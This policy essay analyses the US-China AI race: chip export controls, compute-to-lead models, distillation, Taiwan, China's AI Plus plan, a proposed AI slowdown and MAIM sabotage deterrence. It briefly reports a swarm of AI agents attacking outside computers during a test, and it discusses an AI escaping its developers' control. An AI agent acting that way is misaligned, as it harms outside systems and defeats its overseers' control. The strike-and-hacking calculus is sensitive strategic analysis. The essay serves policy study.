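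The day before, Washington had moved against a different source of compute. Chinese companies could rent time on Nvidia's best chips in other countries because the Commerce Department had long treated computing capacity as a service outside its rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Most exports of advanced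 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

The rule may not survive in this form. The department had backed a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that officials thought they needed a new law. The announcement also credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that the department in charge of export controls did not want it.

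### How chips turn into capability

AI companies use compute to train models, run them, and test ideas for the next ones. Training on more compute generally produces a better model, but each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. A country's lag in time is therefore much smaller than its disadvantage in chips.

A simple model converts a compute advantage into a lead in time. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, both use equally good methods, and the effective compute behind the best models grows G-fold a year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after ln k / ln G years. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, and that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Together these rates make G roughly 12, so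 a fivefold compute advantage is worth about eight months, a tenfold advantage 11 months, and a hundredfold advantage only 22.

If progress slowed to fourfold a year, the fivefold advantage would equal a lead of 14 months. Controls therefore produce a longer lead when AI is improving slowly, but a lead is also less frightening then.

The number of copies of a model a country can run, however, grows in proportion to its chips. With a fifth of the US's compute, China could run about a fifth as many copies of an equally demanding model. A shortage of chips may therefore limit how widely China's companies and army can use AI long after its best model has nearly caught up with the best American one.

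### How much compute each country has

In 2025 Epoch AI counted the world's known AI supercomputers and found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. In the model above, that five-to-one ratio gives a lag of about eight months, close to what the ECI shows. The agreement could be luck, because Epoch thought its list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and owners in China have good reason not to disclose what they have.

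Estimates of the separate sources of Chinese compute vary even more.

| Source of compute | Low estimate | High estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips made in 2025 | 200,000 | About 800,000 | Stockpiled parts and rejected chips |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 | Several hundred thousand | Few shipments come to light |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | None admitted | 600,000 admitted | Beijing's decision |
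| Rented capacity abroad | $44 billion of Nvidia sales a year | $62 billion | Who the final users are |

The lower Huawei figure comes from Kessler, who told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated about 800,000, partly because it thought Huawei still had a large stock of parts from TSMC. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 per cent of the H200's rated speed, so if every chip were a 910C, Huawei's output would have equalled 160,000 to 640,000 H200s. Actual performance would be lower because the 910C has slower memory and less mature software. But the chips may be good enough for serious work, since DeepSeek trained V4 on them, according to JPMorganChase.

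The smuggling range comes from CNAS, whose middle estimate is 140,000 chips. More recent evidence confirms that smuggling occurs but not its scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 1 December 2026 he testified to members of Congress behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged the diversion of some American AI chips, though not specifically Nvidia's. A committee statement in CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* says only that Huang would not answer when asked whether he stood by his earlier denials. Until the committees publish the transcript, his testimony adds little to the estimates.

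Rented capacity may be the largest source of advanced American compute for Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is about five to six times Nvidia's annual licensed sales to China at the latest quarter's rate of $2.4 billion a quarter. The forecast is only a rough guide to Chinese use, because the rule also affects other buyers in the five countries. Nvidia expected no loss of revenue, since other customers were waiting for the chips.

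Counting chips also doesn't account for gains in training efficiency. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, in 2.79 million chip-hours. On 750 chips of the same speed, that would take about five months. A Chinese company could therefore repeat the run in a rented data centre without reaching the new threshold. V3 is two years old and a frontier model now needs far more compute, but as training becomes more efficient, companies can train a better model each year while staying below a fixed threshold.

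These errors affect any estimate of the lag. If China had four times as much compute as outsiders believed, it would be nearly seven months closer under the model above, which is about the entire gap on the ECI. Chip counts can't establish how far behind China is, but they can show whether it has the means to use AI on a large scale.

### Routes that need fewer chips

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still extracting outputs from American models through disguised routes. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic based the attribution on internet addresses, account data and confirmation from other companies. Outsiders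 cannot check this evidence without the logs.

Even if the count is right, distillation does not replace ordinary training. At an assumed 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per exchange, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small, well-chosen set of examples can teach a particular skill. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to teach smaller models to reason. By that standard, the roughly 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and the 3.4 million it attributed to Moonshot are enough to matter a great deal. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, so the evidence that DeepSeek distilled Claude is the weakest.

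In April, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of large-scale distillation, and the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the charge. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages in its training data contained some. Its denial is plausible but does not cover what it did later.

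Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, would close the gap much faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary 100-megabit connection could carry in about 22 hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model and skill to build the next one. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies, but the files he stole concerned chips and data-centre systems, not weights. Stealing a frontier model would be a more serious provocation, and the victim might not discover the theft until a competitor released a suspiciously capable model.

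Chinese researchers can also read what others publish or work out the same ideas themselves. In September 2024, OpenAI announced a model that reasoned step by step but kept its method private. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing its own method. Whatever part distillation played, every competitor could tell from OpenAI's announcement alone that the approach worked. Export controls cannot prevent this, although a company short of chips can test fewer such ideas.

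### Whether controls keep the peace

The case for controls assumes that some leads are safer than others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2024 that democracies should seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, partly by blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to chips. The democracies could then offer a share of the benefits to countries that cooperated. A lead might also let American companies spend a few months on safety without falling behind. Controls also appeal to a government that fears a rival's breakthrough, because refusing to sell chips is much milder than sabotaging a data centre.

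Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, rejects this case in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025. He argues that Beijing sees the controls as a sign that Washington wants to hold China down, and that they provoke retaliation, push Chinese companies to build their own supply chain, and make cooperation on AI safety less likely. He thinks that if each government believes the first to reach AGI will dominate the other, uncertainty about who is ahead could lead to attacks on data centres.

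Events largely support him on retaliation. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in response to tighter chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony. Beijing added limits on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump's tariffs, and expanded them in October. The two presidents then agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea.

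Yet the retaliation ended in a deal. JPMorganChase finds that dependence on Chinese minerals made Washington reluctant to hit back. Each country could hurt the other's industry, and so far that seems to have kept the dispute at the lowest level of escalation.

China responded similarly to the November rule. Its foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A week later China extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Beijing may have seen the rule as the work of one faction in Washington. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, suggests in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that divisions within the administration gave Xi a reason to protect his relationship with Trump. Beijing could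 find the same control far more threatening if it came from a united American government.

The extension is also short. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 and the minerals suspension ends on 27 January. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February to get licences. Three possible occasions for retaliation therefore fall within six weeks.

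Triolo's claim about self-sufficiency is harder to test. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022, but Chinese companies worked harder on AI chips after the bans began. The bans may have sped up Huawei considerably in 2022, but Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s suggests that lifting the bans now would do little to slow it.

Fearon's argument about preventive war helps explain why each side of this debate can be partly right. In the earlier example, both states begin with an even chance of winning, and the declining state attacks if its rival's chance will rise above about 57 per cent next year. If China's chance were going to rise to 60 per cent, controls that kept it at 50 would remove the United States' motive to attack. But if the controls would instead raise the American chance to 60 per cent, they would give China an equally strong motive. Controls that prevent a decisive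 advantage are therefore safer than controls that would create one. When American officials speak of winning the race, they make it hard for Beijing to tell which kind it faces.

### Taiwan's factories

TSMC makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, including every H200, mostly in Taiwan. This gives both governments a reason to avoid a war there, because American AI companies would lose most of their supply of new chips and Chinese companies would lose whatever they now buy, smuggle or rent. Capturing the factories would probably not help China much, because they depend on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, materials and engineers.

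Export controls weaken China's reason for restraint toward Taiwan, because a country that cannot buy TSMC's best chips loses less if TSMC stops producing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20. Each year the United States adds 90 units from Taiwan and 10 from elsewhere, while China adds 10 from Taiwan and 10 of its own. After three years, the United States still has five times as much compute as China. If Taiwan's factories stop at the start, it has only 2.6 times as much, even though China's own production has not increased. Triolo fears that Beijing might act against Taiwan for this reason if it believed that American companies were close to AGI.

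Selling more chips to China would restore some of China's stake in the factories, but only if Beijing allows the imports. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports, with weak sourcing, that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers have suspended some shipments to China since the November rule. If that is right, it would reduce China's stake further.

The United States depends on Taiwan's chip factories, which gives it a strong reason to defend the island. But if an invasion seemed likely to succeed, it might prefer to destroy the factories rather than risk China using them. Building factories in America reduces this dependence, and might lead Beijing to expect a weaker American defence later, or to think that a halt in Taiwanese production would do much damage only for the next few years. The second belief is more dangerous because it gives Beijing a reason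 to act early. Even then, Beijing would take several years to gain on American compute, while the harm from a war would begin at once, so chips alone seem unlikely to cause an invasion.

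## China's AI Plus programme and American race policy

The danger of a lead in AI depends partly on what each government wants AI for. A seven-month lag is alarming in a race for AGI if the winner could dominate the loser, but it matters much less if both countries mostly want better factories and hospitals. American officials often talk of a race. China's central government has set targets for using AI but none for reaching AGI, although some of China's largest AI companies say they want to build it.

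### What AI Plus asks for

AI Plus is China's national plan for spreading AI through the economy. The State Council (2025), the country's central government, released it in August 2025 and told every ministry and province to use AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, public administration and international cooperation. Many of the plan's suggestions are practical, such as drones for farms, virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis and software to supervise public tenders.

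Under the plan, smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) should reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China should have become what the State Council calls a smart economy and society. The plan does not define the penetration rate, so it could refer to people, companies or devices sold. On most definitions, China could meet both penetration targets with models well behind the American ones, because a phone assistant can be useful without running on the most capable model.

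The State Council also wants better models, but it sets no target for how capable they should be. It supports research into new model designs and more efficient training, as well as AI chips, very large computing clusters and long-term state investment. It wants AI to help in "maintaining and shaping national security" but doesn't mention the armed forces, though Beijing would be very unlikely to publish military plans in such a document. A later plan for manufacturing, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, which creates a market for the companies that build China's best models.

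### American talk of winning

The clearest American call for a race to AGI is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations, according to the technology news site MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission had in mind an AGI that would beat the best human minds at every task. The commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation was not binding. But Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, found a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

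The Trump administration has made winning the AI race its official aim, and in July 2025 it published its AI policy under the title "Winning the Race". According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, when people proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". He didn't define winning, which could mean selling the most chips, having the best model or being first to AGI. Only the last of these comes close to a decisive advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks anyone who wants to lead in AI to specify on which capabilities, by how much and for how long.

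AI companies helped to spread the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that America had to win the "AI war". Wang took it out the day after attending Trump's inauguration. Anthropic argues that a Chinese lead would be among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI, partly because AI could automate repression. Both companies had a commercial interest in persuading people, which is a reason to check their claims about China but doesn't make them false.

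### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He thinks China is concentrating on cheaper models, wider use of AI, robots and other physical products, and its own chips. He does, however, compare China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project.

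The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* presents the opposite view, that Beijing wants both AGI and wide use of AI and expects each to support the other. The best evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of humans. In 2023 the city published measures for exploring new routes to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai listed five branches of AGI research in April 2025. That month, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

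These programmes show that Chinese officials have funded research under the name of AGI for years, but not that the national leadership has made it a priority. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which would cover an ordinary chatbot. A "general AI" contest in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies was about applications, so the broader meaning fits it better. Xi was speaking about AI as a whole. The foundation's argument is weakest on AI Plus, because it treats targets for devices and agents as targets for "applied AGI".

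Analysts can overinterpret American documents in the same way. An article on the website China-US Focus presents Trump's 2019 executive order on AI as part of a strategy for leadership in AGI, although the order was about AI in general. If each side's analysts read "AGI" into the other's ordinary technology policy, both will conclude that there is a race, even if there isn't one.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes a position between Chan and the Jamestown Foundation. Its author, Jacob Stokes, considers four interpretations of what is happening in China and concludes that the truth is a messy, changing mix of all four. He finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never. His conclusion fits the evidence better than either firmer answer, but it is also harder to disprove, since almost any new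 Chinese policy would be compatible with a mix.

Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek has also talked about trying to reach AGI. Such statements may be sincere, but they also help attract investors and researchers, and they don't reveal what the government wants. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports a Chinese expert's claim that big companies pursue AGI but that it does not drive Party policy. Kulacki doesn't name the expert, who was speaking at a meeting meant to improve relations and had a reason to reassure foreigners.

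The difference between a government's aims and its companies' aims may not last. Beijing could end up controlling AGI without seeking it, because if Alibaba built it, the Party could take charge of the company's models and staff within weeks. Company aims therefore affect whether China reaches AGI, while state aims affect how much money and computing power go into the attempt and how quickly the army would get the result.

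Spending seems to support Chan. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. China's new state venture fund, which has robotics among its main targets, is worth $138 billion in total, about a fifth of what those four companies planned to spend in one year. A government determined to reach AGI first by training ever larger models would probably spend more.

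However, Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't get the chips or the capital. Chan gives both as reasons why China has specialised in efficiency and adoption. A government that expects to lose one race also has a motive to say it is running a different one. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. According to the journal American Affairs, one group doubts that larger language models will get there and puts its hopes in robots and cars that learn from the physical world. If they are right, some of the money for robots is also money for AGI. The view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity is probably more influential in China, according to the journal.

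Public documents can do little to settle whether Beijing is secretly racing to AGI, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret race at 40 per cent. A plan like AI Plus would leave AGI out of its targets 90 per cent of the time if there were no race, and still 80 per cent of the time if there were one, because governments don't publish secret aims. After reading AI Plus, the analyst should lower the estimate only to 37 per cent. If Beijing then gave one laboratory most of the country's best chips, and this was ten times as likely in a race as without one, the estimate should rise to about 86 per cent.

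Outsiders would first have to notice such an order. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an older study of Chinese work towards AGI, warned that the United States and its allies lacked the means to gather information in enough detail.

### How each side could misread the other

The earlier example of preventive war shows why uncertainty about a rival's aims is dangerous. War was worth 4 units to the declining state, and a lasting even split was worth 5. If the rival was secretly growing stronger, an even split this year followed by a worse deal later would be worth only 1.4. A state that can't tell which kind of rival it faces does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a secret race is above 28 per cent, so it might attack a rival that was probably not racing. The analyst's 37 per cent is above this threshold, so a document like AI Plus would not be reassuring enough. As before,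 nuclear weapons weaken the case for war much more than the case for sabotage.

There are at least four ways to misread the situation.

| Mistaken belief | Likely response | How it raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Washington thinks Beijing is racing to AGI, and it isn't | Tighter controls, plans for sabotage | Beijing retaliates or starts to race |
| Washington thinks Beijing isn't racing, and it is | Little monitoring, no talks about AGI | Washington finds out late and has little time to bargain |
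| Beijing thinks Washington is secretly building AGI, and it isn't | A Chinese crash programme | Washington takes the programme as proof of a race |
| Beijing dismisses American work on AGI as hype, and it isn't | Few precautions | A breakthrough causes sudden alarm |

Stokes's advice shows how hard it is to guard against one of these mistakes without encouraging another. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse deciding when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. It also wants them to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. At an online event, Stokes said the Pentagon and other agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, which could include strikes on Chinese data centres. Setting a standard of evidence before a crisis is sensible, because officials would otherwise have to invent one under pressure. But Chinese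 planners may remember only that a former White House official discussed bombing their data centres over AGI, which he doesn't think is Beijing's main goal.

CNAS also gives both governments a reason to worry less. Stokes argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. He adds that AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment. That would make a sudden panic less likely but leave each side unsure whether the other already had it.

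Beijing may have stayed calm so far because it doubted American claims about AI. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, recounts that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a public event why AI had not done more to destabilise US-China relations. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and had listened to what some American laboratories say about AI, he would find even a slim American lead nearly intolerable. The panel mostly left his question unanswered. Xi may think the laboratories are exaggerating, or he may not think a lead of several months would last.

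### The trust deficit as seen from China

*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a "trust deficit" between China and the United States. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says Washington first treated AI as a general-purpose technology, then as the core of national competition, and finally as a matter of national security. As a result, many people in China see American AI rules as a way to contain their country. Each government first asks whether any proposed cooperation would help the other side more.

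*Beyond the AI Race* (Xiao) argues that talk of a race leads officials to see even precautions as hostile moves. Such talk also makes cooperation politically risky, because anyone who supports it seems to be giving up an advantage. This is a security dilemma driven by language as well as by the usual weapons and alliances.

Xiao's history leaves out Beijing's part in the change. As early as 2018, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic lever for winning the global technology competition. The Jamestown Foundation quotes that speech as evidence of Chinese ambition, just as Xiao quotes American documents. Neither government needed the other's example to start using the language of competition, but each can now cite the other's use of it.

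Xiao also identifies a disagreement about how trust develops. In Western security policy, rules and inspections can build trust gradually. Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation. An American offer to begin with inspections could therefore strike Beijing as a demand for secrets, and a Chinese request to improve relations first could strike Washington as stalling. Xiao thinks full trust is unrealistic and recommends small technical exchanges, such as sharing information about AI failures.

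### Would an American slowdown calm the rivalry?

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was starting to speed up the development of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers during a test. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits to the pace, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in.

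Amodei wanted to keep China from taking the lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backed to prevent it, including limits on sales of chips and chipmaking machines and action against unauthorised distillation. Trump still rejected the idea of pacing AI development because it risked losing to China, and Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* quotes him as calling safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump.

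Amodei combined a slowdown with measures against China because a slowdown by American companies alone would shrink their lead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, both countries have been improving at the same pace, and only American companies halve their pace. After 14 months they would have gained seven months for safety work, and China would have caught up. Each month gained this way shortens the lead by a month. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than the whole lead on this estimate. The rest would have to come from slowing China down or from an agreement with it.

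The result would change if Chinese companies depend on American progress. If half of their improvement comes from copying or learning from American models, that improvement would also slow, to three-quarters of its former pace. The lead would then last 28 months and leave 14 months for safety work. Nobody knows the real share. Chan thinks that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories are making real innovations.

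An American slowdown might not narrow the country's lead over China. Amodei thinks American progress has sped up drastically since the summer. If companies gave up only that increase and China kept its earlier pace, the lead would stay about the same. Critics who assume that any restraint would give China the lead are measuring the slowdown from the old pace, but it may start from a much faster one.

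Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". The ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy, although Trump opposed its main proposal. Chinese officials may see little difference between American companies and the US government, or they may have found the essay useful as propaganda.

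Chinese researchers had more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robotics and AI in Shenzhen, argued that a company which describes AI as decisive for national security itself becomes "strategic infrastructure". If Beijing accepts this argument, it has less reason to distinguish Anthropic's aims from Washington's.

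Xiang has a point, because a slowdown combined with tighter controls could look to Beijing like an attempt to preserve the American lead at lower risk to the United States. Amodei's wording did not make cooperation more likely. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a "grave danger".

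A slowdown without tighter controls would probably calm Beijing more, because it would reduce the fear of being at America's mercy. It would also alarm Washington, which seems to consider no lead large enough. As the two countries drew level, small errors in measurement could lead each to think it was ahead. Fearon thought this kind of disagreement about strength could cause a war.

Gradual shifts in power leave more room for deals than sudden ones, so the speed of change probably matters more than the size of the gap. If both governments could see that American progress had slowed, the risk of a preventive attack should fall even if China gained some ground. But Beijing has little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, and secret progress would look the same from outside as no progress. Chinese evaluators, or inspections designed by both governments, would be more convincing.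 Amodei leaves such coordination for his third step, although he says the steps don't have to happen in order.

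## The proposal to deter a race by threatening sabotage

A government that can't tell whether its rival is secretly racing could threaten to wreck any AI project that goes too far. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claimed that great powers will do this anyway, and that the threat could keep the peace. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang is the executive who had told Trump, less than two months before the paper was published, that America had to win the "AI war".

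### How the threat is meant to work

The argument is that a rival's superintelligence could endanger a state without one, whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that controlled it could dominate everyone else, as the Conquistadors dominated the Aztecs. If the rival lost control, the AI itself could threaten everyone. So even a government that trusted its rival's intentions would have a reason to stop the project.

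A rival state would probably also have the means to sabotage a project. Training a frontier model takes large data centres and a great deal of electricity, which spies can study and saboteurs can reach. If every government knows this, none should try for dominance, because it would expect to lose its project to sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. It begins with espionage, which helps a state choose targets, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs badly. Above that are open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, then wider hostilities. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds harsher possibilities, including assassinating leading researchers and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics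 across the continent.

MAIM is both a description and a piece of advice. Hendrycks and colleagues think that mutual sabotage is already the default, and they also recommend ways to keep it stable. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assesses the two claims separately. As a prediction, he says, MAIM requires three things to be true:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely, in his judgement).
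- If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If both of those hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The estimates are personal judgements, and small changes to them compound. Raising each by ten points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 per cent. His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance, which he doesn't calculate, that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome is the most worrying, though refusing need not lead to war.

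Delaney thinks that whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long delay, and how good a future shared between China and the United States would be compared with one that America dominates. Some risk of war may be worth accepting to slow superintelligence down if it will probably escape control, but not if making it safe is easy.

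### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. In both cases a state holds back because it expects a ruinous response. But under MAIM a state attacks first, to stop a research programme that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas under MAD it retaliates after an attack.

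Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that relying on sabotage reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither had to act in a hurry. But a state that relies on preventive sabotage must act before its rival's project succeeds. In an earlier RAND reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

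The comparison is also weak because a nuclear attack is obvious, while a bid for superintelligence may look much like ordinary commercial research until very late. In practice, MAIM would probably be closer to the Stuxnet operation against Iran than to MAD.

### When an attack would pay

A simple condition shows when a government would gain by attacking a rival's AI project. It attacks if q × s × L > C, where:

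- q is the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive advantage
- s is the chance that an attack would prevent this
- L is the attacker's loss if the rival does gain the advantage
- C is the expected cost of retaliation.

The two leaders below are considering a missile strike on the same data centre. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Sceptical leader | Frightened leader |
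|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive advantage (q) | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that the strike works (s) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss if the rival succeeds (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Expected benefit of the strike (q × s × L) | 5 | 30 |
| Expected cost of retaliation (C) | 20 | 20 |
| Decision | No strike | Strike |

The leaders differ only in their beliefs. The frightened leader strikes because they put the danger at 60 per cent, above the break-even point of 40 per cent. The sceptical leader would still do nothing if the rival doubled its computing power without anyone noticing. But that leader would strike if a false rumour of a breakthrough convinced them that the danger was 60 per cent, even though the rival's AI had not improved.

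Hacking would be more tempting than a missile strike. Suppose it has only a 30 per cent chance of working but an expected downside of 2. Even the sceptical leader would then hack, since the expected benefit is 3. The frightened leader would also prefer hacking, because it has a net value of 16 and the strike only 10. But if better computer security cut the chance of successful hacking to 5 per cent, its net value would fall to 1 and the strike would become the better choice. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want AI companies to have the strongest possible cybersecurity, because a rival that can hack a project has less reason to bomb it.

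The condition is too simple to predict a real decision. A government could also wait for better intelligence or offer a deal, and an attack is more likely to delay a project than to end it. But research at RAND supports the main point about beliefs. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) presents three scenarios for how pressure to attack early could lead to war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, links the highest risk of attack to leaders who believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the winner's lead to last.

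According to the newsletter Import AI, this finding poses a dilemma, because teaching officials how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also make them more willing to attack. In the condition above, a persuasive briefing raises both q and L. Similarly, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's crisis exercises who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

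Burdette and Demelash still think war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it first. This would reverse the threat in MAIM, which is mostly about a follower attacking a leader. In terms of the condition, a state that already has AGI may have a higher q because it no longer has to guess what the technology can do. Its AI may also help it attack successfully and defend against retaliation, which raises s and lowers C. On this view, China could be in more danger shortly after an American breakthrough than the United States was shortly before it.

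### The objections to MAIM

Delaney collected the main objections from critics at RAND, his own institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and included replies to many of them.

**Red lines.** Nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. The obvious red line is AI that improves itself, but the share of AI research done by machines can grow gradually. The United States could also enlarge its training runs in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Rehman and colleagues doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

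Delaney replies that a threat can work without a precise limit. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. China could also show where its limits were by starting with a minor cyberattack and waiting for a response. This reply is good if progress takes months or years, but weaker if the decisive step takes a few weeks, because there would be little time to send or interpret a signal. Vague limits may also frighten the leader in the race into slowing down without its rival knowing.

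Sarah Kreps thinks this kind of ambiguity is the main danger in the period before AGI. In her chapter of a joint publication with colleagues, she argues that a faster, more transparent race might therefore be safer than a slow, secretive one. But competition gives both sides a reason to be secretive, so a fast, secretive race seems more likely.

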